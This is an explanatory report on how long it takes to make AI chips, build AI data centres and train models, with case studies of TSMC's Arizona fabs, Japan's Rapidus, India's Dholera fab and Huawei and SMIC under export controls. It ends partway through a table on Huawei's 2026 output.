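# How long it takes to make AI chips, build AI data centres and reach a given level of AI capability

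## The question and how the times are measured

Companies train the most capable AI models in large data centres, on specialised chips that very few factories can make. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asked how long an actor, such as a company or state, would need to make these chips domestically, build such a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability, given what it could already do. For example, they asked how soon China or North Korea could produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

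They asked because some schemes for restraining AI, such as an international halt or a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, work only if rivals can notice a forbidden project and respond before it finishes. They also wanted to know how long governments could keep controlling AI through its chips, since a country that learns to make its own chips escapes that control.

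Barnett and Scher include this question in a list of about 400 and do not try to answer it there. The lead time of a chip, a building or a model is the time from the decision to get it, or from the order, until somebody has it. The question has no single answer because lead time depends heavily on the tools, chips, power, staff, know-how and access to foreign suppliers that an actor has at the start.

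### From wafer to trained model

An AI chip starts as a design by a company such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei. Most chip designers don't own a factory. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and computing, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips.

A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography is the step in which a machine uses light to print each layer's pattern onto the wafer. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. VerWey (2021) notes in *No Permits, No Fabs* that one EUV machine fills 40 freight containers. A fab needs many other machines too, and a big new one can hold 2,000 process tools, according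 to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

The industry labels each generation of process, or node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 2 nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Even with the right tools, a fab usually starts with a low yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and raises it with practice. At a yield of one third, a fab has to process three times as many wafers as it would if every chip worked.

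An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which consists of stacked memory chips made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one finished chip. Both HBM and packaging can limit the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and of TSMC's type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. So a country that learned to make good processors might still have few AI chips. These steps also take time even when every factory is running. A processor leaves the wafer stage roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and enters packaging about 8 weeks before.

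The servers come next. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data centre rack. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid runs through plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building remove the heat. The chips can't run until the building has both power and cooling.

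Training can begin only then. The first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Further rounds of training then refine the result. The length of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees little point in going beyond about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and end up with a better model.

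### Why published times differ

Published times for building a fab range from 19 months to five years. Some of that difference is real, since Taiwan builds faster than the United States, but much of it comes from people measuring between different start and end points.

VerWey averaged the build times of 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020, counting from the start of construction to the start of production and leaving out permits and preparation. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, counts from permits and design in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Bengio and colleagues give a typical range but don't specify when the count starts or ends.

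| Where | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1990–2020 | Construction | Production | 682 days (22 months) | VerWey |
| United States, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 918 days (30 months) | VerWey |
| Taiwan, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 642 days (21 months) | VerWey |
| United States | Permits and design | First wafer production | 38 months | Semiconductor Digest |
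| Taiwan | Permits and design | Handover | 19 months | Exyte |
| Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | 3–5 years | Bengio and colleagues |

For the United States, 30 months of construction plus eight months of permits and design would give 38 months, so the two figures may well agree. But they cover different fabs, and the match could be partly luck. For Taiwan, the 19-month figure is the shorter one even though the period it covers starts earlier. This is probably because that period also ends earlier, when the builder hands the plant to its owner.

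The choice of end point affects a common industry comparison. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, told a symposium that building a fab takes twice as long in the West as in Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest reports the evidence as 38 months to first wafers in America and about 20 months for one very large Taiwanese plant. If those 20 months ended at handover rather than at first wafers, the true gap is smaller. In VerWey's figures, which measure both places the same way, the ratio is about 1.4.

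An average like VerWey's is a base rate, a forecast based on how long comparable projects took, before adjusting for the case at hand. A base rate is a decent starting point, though VerWey's mixes old and advanced fabs and excludes expansions of existing plants.

A fab that has started its first wafers may also be far from volume production, meaning steady output at a scale and yield that customers can rely on. The gap is even longer for a new technology. China had a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, but it had made no working chips by that December. TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters, gave 2028 as the official target for working chips and 2030 as the more likely date. The measured length of the project therefore depends on whether it ends with the prototype or with working chips.

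Data centres have the same problem. Epoch AI tracks the largest American sites using satellite images and permits, and measures build time from when land clearing becomes visible. It counts a building as operational 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if power or cooling is still missing, and separately records when the whole campus passes one gigawatt. Companies use "operational" more loosely, some to mean that a site is drawing power and others that its computers are running.

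The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This can understate the full time, because buyers order the items with the longest delivery times long before anyone clears land. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that a big part of Google's spending that year went on deposits for gas turbines for 2028 and 2029. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. Time to power, the time until a site has the electricity it needs to run, can therefore be much longer than construction time.

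### Two formulas

A rough sum ties the steps together:

*Total time ≈ the longer of (chip supply, powered site) + installation + training*

The total counts only the longer of the chip time and the site time, because an actor can pursue both at once. Suppose the chips take 34 months, the powered building 24, installation 5 and training 3. The total is 42 months, and finishing the building a year early would not shorten it. This total is approximate because chips arrive in batches and a developer can start training on part of a cluster. Epoch's figure of 150 days between roof and operation already includes fitting out the racks and the network, so adding installation to a site time taken from Epoch would count it twice.

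For an actor that makes its own chips, the chip term has a formula of its own:

*Time to gather N chips = ramp-up time + N ÷ monthly output*

If ramp-up takes 24 months and output is then 10,000 chips a month, 100,000 chips take 24 + 10 = 34 months and a million take 24 + 100 = 124 months. Ramp-up and production take equal time at 240,000 chips. Below that number, how soon production starts matters more than how large it gets, and above it the reverse is true.

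The formula pessimistically assumes zero output until the ramp-up ends. If output instead rose in a straight line from zero to 10,000 chips a month over those 24 months, the actor would have its 100,000 chips after about 22 months. So "a 24-month ramp" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the 24 months end at the first sellable chip or at full output.

Chips also differ in computing capacity, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. If the home-made chip has half the capacity of an H100, the 34 months become 44.

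The wait for power can be longer than all of these times. 100,000 chips drawing about a kilowatt each need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Electrical Contractor reports that a connection of that size takes seven years on average in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. In the example above, an actor who built there and waited for the grid would need 92 months, and the chips would spend four years in storage.

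The number of chips needed depends on what "a given level of capability" means. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was trained on a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. Computing for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, so Epoch expected the largest run two years later to need the equivalent of about 2.5 million. At 10,000 H100-class chips a month, that would take 274 months, or nearly 23 years, and frontier training would need even more chips long before then.

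With the same fab, matching an old model gets easier over time, unlike keeping up with the leaders. Epoch AI's central estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. After two years, an actor who could use those algorithms would need only about a ninth as many chips to match Grok 4, and could have them in month 25.

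*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two often-confused measures of the distance between two developers. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. They can differ because the follower learns partly from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer.

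### Four starting positions

A rich buyer with full access to the chip market does not need to build a fab. It waits for its turn in the queue and then for the months of manufacture, and it can pay to shorten the queue, even if only by pushing another buyer back. Getting a site with power often takes longer than getting the chips, as does hiring people who have trained a large model before.

A country may be able to buy chipmaking tools but have no advanced process of its own. ASML will sell it EUV machines, and foreign partners may license it a process, but its engineers have never run one at volume. Almost all the uncertainty is in how long the ramp-up takes to reach a yield good enough for a customer to trust. The country can buy finished chips abroad in the meantime, so a slow fab need not delay its AI models.

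Export controls remove most of that option. China has fabs, engineers and plenty of electricity, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022, and the United States and its allies also restrict sales of EUV machines and HBM. China's chip makers have to rely on what they can make, already own or obtain some other way. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing capacity. A country in this position already has part of N when the clock starts, and its monthly output matters more than the date of its first chip.

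A party that has agreed to hold back may still have its chips, powered buildings and staff. In that case, the first three terms of the sum are close to zero, and a breakout (a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed not to make one) takes about as long as the remaining research and training. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen that time by dismantling data centres and chip plants. This would add the time for chip supply and construction back into the sum.

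## How TSMC moved an advanced chip process to Arizona

When TSMC decided to build a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, it was already making the same generation of chips in Taiwan, had customers for them and could buy every tool it needed. It still took about four and a half years from the announcement to volume production, and almost another year before the fab produced its first finished wafer of AI chips. A company that lacks any of these advantages will probably take longer.

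### The first fab

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 with a budget of $12 billion. Construction began in April 2021, according to a company fact sheet on the industry forum SemiWiki, and the first tools arrived around December 2022. That month TSMC (2022) still expected to start making 4 nm chips in 2024.

In July 2023 TSMC said it had too few skilled workers to install the tools, and postponed the start of production to 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that the fab began making engineering wafers, which are used to test the process, in April 2024. TSMC says volume production began in the fourth quarter of that year, ahead of the revised date.

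Sources disagree about how late the fab was. *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of TSMC in Arizona, puts volume production in early 2025 and calls the fab roughly a year late. By TSMC's own date, production started just within the year it had originally promised. Production began 42 to 44 months after the start of construction. The hardware site TechPowerUp gives nearly five years from groundbreaking, but that is about the time from the project's announcement to production.

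Nvidia said in April 2025 that production of its Blackwell AI chips had begun at TSMC's plant in Phoenix. The two companies showed the first finished wafer in October 2025, 65 months after TSMC announced the plant. The chips on the wafer still needed packaging.

### What took the time

Permits, design and other preparation took the first 11 months, and could have taken much longer. VerWey notes that permits under the Clean Air Act can take 12 to 18 months for a large project, and that full federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. A federal subsidy can trigger such a review, but TSMC did not have to wait for one because it broke ground before Congress passed its chip subsidies in 2022. A company that waited for a subsidy before starting construction might have been delayed by years.

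Building the shell and the clean room, the hall with filtered air where the tools stand, took the next 20 months. The building has to keep out vibration as well as dust. By some estimates, a modern fab also uses around five million gallons of water a day. The shell accounts for only 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab, according to VerWey, and tools account for most of the rest.

Installing enough of the tools to run a wafer took another 16 months. Workers have to connect each machine to power, gases, water and exhaust, and then calibrate it, and the labour shortage slowed this work. Delivery of the tools seems to have been less of a problem. TSMC's finance chief said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company prepares capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance. A new chipmaker would have lower priority for the same machines.

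The next step was process qualification, in which engineers run test wafers, measure the chips and adjust the tools until the results meet the specification. In Arizona this took six to eight months, which is short given how long a wafer takes to get through a fab. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, said this takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. At the advanced-process pace, six to eight months allows only one or two full passes if each has to wait for the results of the last.

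Ten successive rounds of 14 to 20 weeks would take about three to four years, though engineers can learn faster from partial runs and overlapping batches. TSMC could hardly have qualified the process so quickly if it had not already corrected most of the faults in Taiwan. A company that starts without an advanced process, as Japan's Rapidus did, must go through far more of these rounds.

TSMC also skipped most of the usual gradual rise in yield. Fortune reported in October 2024 that early yields in Arizona were higher than those in Taiwan. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, later said yields at the two locations were comparable, according to *TSMC chip production in Phoenix ahead of schedule*.

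### Whether practice helped

TSMC has since started four more fabs on the site. The second and third are far enough along to compare with the first.

| | First fab (4 nm) | Second fab (3 nm) | Third fab (2 nm or newer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | April 2021 | By December 2022 | April 2025 |
| Tools start to arrive | About December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | September 2027 (planned) |
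| Volume production | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (planned) |
| Construction to tools | 20 months | At least 46 months | 29 months |
| Tools to volume production | 22–24 months | 7–11 months | Not known |
| Construction to volume production | 42–44 months | At least 55 months | Not known |

The second fab is taking longer than the first, measured from the start of construction, but TSMC was not always trying to build it quickly. It first planned to start production in 2026, then postponed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for more chips, Focus Taiwan reported. The building was complete by then, according to SemiWiki's transcript of that month's earnings call. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) put the arrival of the tools in the fourth quarter,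 so the building stood without them for most of a year. In July, Wei told an analyst that the schedule for the newest Arizona investment would depend on the market.

The stage after the tools arrive took about two years at the first fab, and TSMC plans for it to take less than one at the second. TSMC now has trained staff in Phoenix, and its suppliers have followed it there. *Epilogue* counts more than sixty semiconductor companies that have announced expansions in Arizona since 2020. However, the labour shortage delayed the first fab during this stage. If it added a year, the stage would otherwise have taken 10 to 12 months, only slightly longer than TSMC plans for the second fab. TSMC also has yet to meet the second fab's new target, the third quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*, 2026).

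TSMC has allowed nine months more between groundbreaking and the arrival of tools at its third fab than the first fab needed. If it then gets from tools to volume production as fast as it plans to in the second fab, volume production would start between April and August 2028, 36 to 40 months after groundbreaking. At the first fab's pace, it would start in the third quarter of 2029.

So there is only weak evidence that practice has made each fab quicker to build, but practice has probably made it easier to build several at once. By July 2026 TSMC was preparing the site for a fourth fab, and on 4 December it broke ground on a fifth, according to AMD (2026), one of its customers. That fab has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TrendForce reported in August that the site should eventually hold ten fabs and two packaging plants.

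### Building in Taiwan, Japan and China

TSMC builds much faster at home. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on that month's earnings call. That would be 15 to 20 months from announcement to volume production, against 53 to 55 for the first Arizona fab. The comparison somewhat overstates Taiwan's advantage, because the new fab joins an established cluster, TSMC may have begun preparing before the announcement, and the date is only a plan. But those things are also part of starting a fab in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites Exyte for two further reasons, which are that American permits take longer and American builders don't work around the clock.

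Japan falls in between. TSMC started building its first fab in Kumamoto in April 2022 and reached volume production in late 2024, about 32 months later. That fab makes older, simpler chips. TSMC had begun building a second fab there by October 2025. It will make 3 nm chips from 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

VerWey's data on 635 fabs covers a longer period, from 1990 to 2020. The table shows his average build time in days by region, for all new fabs and for those that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month.

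| Region | All new fabs | Very large fabs | Number of very large fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 666 | 7 |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 | 7 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 | 4 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | – | – |
| China | 701 | 655 | 32 |
| Americas | 736 | – | – |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 | 4 |

The regional averages range from 1.6 to 2.1 years, a smaller spread than the recent contrast between Arizona and Tainan suggests. The American average for a new fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s, about the same as Taiwan's, to 918 days in the 2010s. Over the same period, the number of new American projects fell from 55 to 22 per decade. China's rose from 14 in the 1990s to 95 in the 2010s, and its average time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

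VerWey attributes much of the American delay to permits. He counts from the start of construction, so the 918 days don't include any wait for permission to break ground, but permits can still slow a project after that. Intel, for example, saved hundreds of working days at a fab in Oregon because a flexible air permit let it change 150 to 200 pieces of equipment and process steps without a new review each time. Lack of practice may also contribute, since a country that starts two fabs a year keeps fewer experienced crews than one that starts nine or ten.

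Governments in Asia also do some of the preparation themselves. Singapore offers plots that already have power and roads, and Taiwan's investment authority helped the American memory maker Micron find land and recruit staff. China's speed is a weaker guide to how fast a Chinese chipmaker could build a fab today. Foreign companies such as Samsung and TSMC own most of the large advanced fabs in VerWey's Chinese sample, and they could buy tools that export controls now keep from Chinese companies.

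VerWey's averages are all under three years, while people usually quote three to five years for a new fab. Both can be right, because the time depends on which milestones are used. TSMC's first Arizona fab took 36 months from the start of construction to the first engineering wafers and 42 to 44 months to volume production. Measured from the announcement, volume production took 53 to 55 months. VerWey's averages are probably also lower partly because they include older, simpler fabs.

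Wei gave an even longer time on the July 2026 call, when discussing A14, the generation after 2 nm. He said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and ramp up production. TSMC didn't have to develop the process for Arizona because it had already done so in Taiwan.

### Packaging and memory

The first Arizona fab can process more than 20,000 wafers a month. Roughly 60 processors the size of the one in an H100 fit on a wafer. If a tenth of the wafers were used for AI processors of that size and half the processors worked, the fab would supply about 60,000 working processors a month.

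In 2025 the Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging before they could become finished AI chips, because TSMC had no packaging plant in the United States. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also came from abroad, mostly from SK Hynix in South Korea. Flying the wafers to Taiwan adds days to a process that takes months, so it hardly lengthens the lead time while trade with Taiwan is normal. If a war or blockade cut Taiwan off, Phoenix could keep making processors, but nobody nearby could turn them into AI chips at the same scale.

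In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, may start packaging chips there first. It said in October 2025 that its new plant near Phoenix would start production in early 2028. That would be more than three years after TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production, and nearly eight years after TSMC announced the fab.

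Moving memory production to the United States will take longer. SK Hynix plans to start producing HBM at a plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028, but the plant will stack and package memory chips made in South Korea.

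## How Japan's Rapidus started without an advanced process

In 2022 eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus to make 2 nm chips in Japan. Rapidus could buy foreign tools, and IBM was willing to license it a process. But Japanese companies had stopped developing new processes for processors at around 40 nm, many generations behind 2 nm, so few engineers in the country had run such an advanced process. Four years later Rapidus has a pilot line and working transistors, but it has not begun commercial production. In December 2026 it postponed its AI chips to April 2028 at the earliest.

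### What Rapidus has done so far

According to Electronics For You (2025), IBM had developed 2 nm technology in 2021 and wanted a partner abroad to scale it up. It approached Tetsuro Higashi, a former head of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, who is now Rapidus's chairman. IBM's partnership with Rapidus was announced in December 2022 (Government of Japan, 2024). *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Rapidus then sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, where IBM develops its chip processes.

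Rapidus broke ground in Chitose, Hokkaido, in September 2023. It finished the clean room in 2024 and received its first EUV machine that December, according to AEI, an electronics magazine. The machine printed its first pattern on 1 April 2025, and by June Rapidus had connected more than 200 tools. In July it showed its first 2 nm transistors. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many working chips the company had made.

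Rapidus has since worked on yield, packaging and its process design kit (PDK), the rules and models customers need to design a chip for a particular process. By March 2026 it had given early customers a preliminary kit and built a pilot packaging line at a Seiko Epson plant in Chitose, according to Rapidus (2026).

### What is still only planned

Rapidus had planned to start volume production of both standard chips and AI chips between October 2027 and March 2028. It now plans to make only the standard chips in that period, probably in small numbers, for products such as cars and robots. The AI chips will follow in the fiscal year that starts in April 2028, or later (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, citing Nikkei).

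Even April 2028 looks optimistic for a finished AI chip. Rapidus expects to release the design kit for AI chips around 2028. If a customer had a design ready on 1 January 2028, making the wafers would take three to five months, and packaging and the remaining steps about four more. The first finished chips would arrive between August and October. But a customer will probably need months to adapt its design to the final kit, so 2029 seems more likely.

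The table compares Rapidus with TSMC's first Arizona fab. Every Rapidus figure that ends in volume production is a plan.

| Stage | TSMC, Arizona | Rapidus, standard chips | Rapidus, AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction to first test wafers | 36 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| Test wafers to volume production | 6–8 months | 30–35 months | At least 36 months |
| Announcement or IBM partnership to volume production | 53–55 months | 58–63 months | At least 64 months |

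Rapidus took about half as long as TSMC to get from groundbreaking to test wafers, though its pilot line needed fewer tools than a full fab. But it has allowed roughly four to six times as long as TSMC for the next stage, even for its standard chips, because, unlike TSMC, it has no proven process to copy.

### What a licence and bought tools leave out

Licensing IBM's technology almost certainly saved Rapidus several years of research. The licence covers gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. IBM showed an early chip of this type in 2017 and its 2 nm version in 2021. Rapidus had working transistors 31 months after its partnership with IBM began.

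But IBM gave up its chip factories in 2015 and has never made 2 nm chips in volume. It could teach Rapidus how to make the transistor, but not how to make billions of them reliably at a price customers will pay. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by running a process and find it hard to write down. For example, they learn which small drifts in a machine will ruin a wafer three weeks later.

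Rapidus seems to be stuck on a problem of this kind with SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip. Every advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, and Rapidus needed to produce them reliably by the summer of 2026 to keep to its schedule. In November, people familiar with the project said it still could not make usable SRAM and was at least months behind, according to East Money's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产* (2026), a Chinese report. They also said that dust in the clean room was a persistent problem, but they thought Rapidus might still succeed, perhaps after a delay of several years.

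Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, considers working memory cells much harder to make than working transistors. A processor has so many memory cells that even rare faults matter. Suppose it has 100 million cells, and faults occur independently. If one cell in ten million is faulty, chips have ten bad cells on average, and only about one chip in 22,000 has none. If one cell in a billion is faulty, about 90% of chips have none. Designers include spare cells to replace bad ones, so the real requirement is looser, but a few working transistors are still weak evidence that a whole chip will work.

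Rapidus replied that it would do its utmost to start volume production on schedule, and that an outside panel had reported progress in September. It declined to discuss technical details. Less than a month later it postponed the AI chips, which an executive told Nikkei was because of growing demands from customers. According to Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, Nikkei also reported problems with production technology and slow improvement in the on-chip memory, so customers' demands are probably only part of the explanation.

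Most fabs process wafers in batches for many of the steps. Rapidus plans to process them one at a time, which should shorten each wafer's trip through the fab and could help Rapidus learn faster. A wafer usually takes 14 to 20 weeks to go through an advanced process, so only six to nine full passes fit one after another into the 30 months between the first test wafers and October 2027. If Rapidus could cut a pass to seven weeks, 18 would fit. According to TechSpot (2026), it is an open question whether this method can be economical at high volume.

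### Customers and money

Rapidus was talking to about 60 potential customers in July 2026, but James found none that had committed to a volume order. The first chip designer to commit takes a large risk, because moving a design to a new manufacturer means redoing much of the work, and poor yields could leave the designer with nothing to sell for a year. Yet Rapidus needs orders to get the practice that improves yields. Satoshi Oyama, an analyst at the consulting firm Grossberg, told Nikkei that the delay matters less than whether Rapidus can reach volume production at a yield that satisfies customers.

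Customers have an alternative in TSMC, which has been making 2 nm chips steadily for Apple since the summer of 2026. If Rapidus keeps to its new schedule, its standard chips will come more than a year after TSMC's, and its AI chips about two years or more after TSMC's. Rapidus hopes to attract smaller customers who want fast delivery or a supplier outside Taiwan.

Low yields also make each working chip expensive. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 60 processors, each working processor costs about $560 at a yield of 60%, but about $3,300 at 10%. A new chipmaker can't charge customers six times the normal price, so somebody has to cover the loss.

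The Japanese state provides most of Rapidus's funding. Its total backing had reached about 2.4 trillion yen ($15 billion) by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026). Global Times puts the planned total at up to 3 trillion yen. It puts investment from 32 private companies at 167.6 billion yen, about a fourteenth of the state's backing by April. The economy ministry also plans to guarantee 550 billion yen of loans.

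Rapidus aims for positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031. Both targets were set before the decision to postpone the AI chips, which were supposed to bring in most of the large orders. Economy minister Ryosei Akazawa said in October that the government was prepared to support the company until it could cover its own costs.

Even with good yields, Rapidus would make only part of an AI chip. It aims for a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month. If it used a tenth of them for large AI processors and half of the processors worked, it would produce 75,000 working processors a month. It would also need a packaging line that could handle that many, and high-bandwidth memory from another company.

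### India's older and safer process

India started with even less experience and chose a much easier process. It had little wafer production beyond a government laboratory in Mohali that makes chips at 180 nm. In February 2024 the government approved a fab that Tata Electronics is building with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC in Dholera, Gujarat. The planned cost is about $11 billion, and the central government pays half. The government originally expected the first chips in December 2026, 34 months after approval.

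PSMC is licensing 28 to 110 nm processes to Tata, helping to design Tata's fab and training its staff. Unlike IBM, PSMC makes chips in volume with the processes it is licensing, so Tata should have fewer faults to find. But PSMC can't take Tata to an advanced node, because it doesn't have one.

Dholera's best process, 28 nm, is far behind the 5 nm-generation process TSMC uses to make the H100 AI chip. TSMC, the industry's leader, took about nine years to go from volume production at 28 nm in 2011 to volume production at 5 nm in 2020. Nvidia's largest 28 nm processor had 8 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so it would take about ten large chips made on Dholera's best process to match the transistor count of one H100. Those chips would use far more power for the same work.

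India could try to skip the generations in between by buying another licence, as Rapidus did to go from founding to a 2 nm prototype in about three years. But Rapidus had far more money than Tata has for Dholera, and it has not yet reached volume production. India would at least start with staff who had run a fab, which is probably Dholera's most useful contribution to a future AI chip.

### Whether smaller powers should try

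Supporters of domestic production argue that a foreign government can cut off a country that depends on imports. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how quickly this can happen with AI models. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

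A Japanese or Indian fab would not have brought those models back. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can achieve more than partial independence. They recommend that smaller countries make sure they can run models domestically, use models with downloadable weights and pool resources with their neighbours, all of which is possible with imported chips.

Unlike online models, chips also keep working after an embargo begins, so a country with full data centres would have a few years before the loss of new supplies became severe. But that isn't long enough to build an advanced fab from nothing, and the embargo might cover chipmaking tools and licences too. A country that wants its own fab as insurance therefore has to start while trade is still open, as Japan did.

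The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* calls self-sufficiency a strategic dead end for middle powers. It says China has spent $150 billion, partly on copying Dutch lithography, and is still several generations behind. By the time a new fab catches up with today's best process, the leaders will have moved on. For example, TSMC plans to start making 1.4 nm chips in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup Rapidus reportedly plans to build 1.4-nanometer fab* (2025), and Rapidus will not start making its 2 nm AI chips before then. The World Economic Forum article recommends that middle powers instead become indispensable in one narrow field, as the Netherlands did with ASML, and counts Rapidus as an example because it emphasises fast, customised production over volume.

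This is a strong argument against a country trying to compete with TSMC, but a weaker one against a country trying to secure its supply of chips. A 2 nm AI chip made in 2029 would be behind the best Taiwanese chips but could still be much better than an H100. The article also argues that a country can move a factory but not the experience gained from running it. TSMC's yields in Arizona are evidence that a company that already has the experience can transfer it, but Rapidus's troubles suggest that the claim is largely true for a newcomer.

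How much security Rapidus gives Japan also depends on the threat. A working fab in Hokkaido would be extremely valuable if a war or blockade stopped exports from Taiwan. It would protect Japan much less against pressure from the United States and its allies, because Rapidus depends on an American process and Dutch EUV machines.

For a country without Japan's toolmakers and chemical companies, stockpiling AI chips may be better insurance against an embargo than starting a chipmaker. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the $15 billion that Japan had committed to Rapidus by April 2026 would buy 500,000 AI chips, with no risk that a new manufacturing process fails. But those chips would age, and the country couldn't replace them during an embargo.

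## How Huawei and SMIC make AI chips under export controls

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs China's leading AI chips, has had far fewer options than Rapidus. It hasn't been able to legally order advanced chips from TSMC since 2020, and its main Chinese manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), can't buy EUV machines. Even so, SMIC made a 7 nm phone chip for Huawei within three years of the cut-off. Huawei expects to have an AI chip with about the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 in early 2027, more than six years after the cut-off.

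Making such chips in large numbers is taking longer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and part of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory.

### From the loss of TSMC to the Ascend 950

In 2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, its first AI chip for data centres, which TSMC made. That May the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. A year later it extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped deliveries in September 2020. The Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei then too, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Huawei had bought as many chips as it could before the deadline, and used up this stock while SMIC worked on a replacement.

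SMIC used DUV machines it already owned to make the Kirin 9000S, a 7 nm phone processor that Huawei launched in 2023 (EnkiAI's *SMIC’s AI Chip Strategy 2026*). TSMC had started volume production at 7 nm in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

Large AI chips are harder to make than phone chips, and Huawei went back to TSMC for its next ones through an intermediary called Sophgo. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies (single pieces of silicon) this way, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Engineers who took apart a 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C processors.

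The roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei produced in 2025 were mostly Chinese designs assembled from Taiwanese and Korean parts, so that total is a poor guide to how many AI chips China could make by itself.

Huawei's 2026 chips are more informative than its earlier ones because Huawei now depends much more on SMIC for processors. The table breaks down Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 1.5 million Ascend chips, by the memory they use. The last column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

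| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
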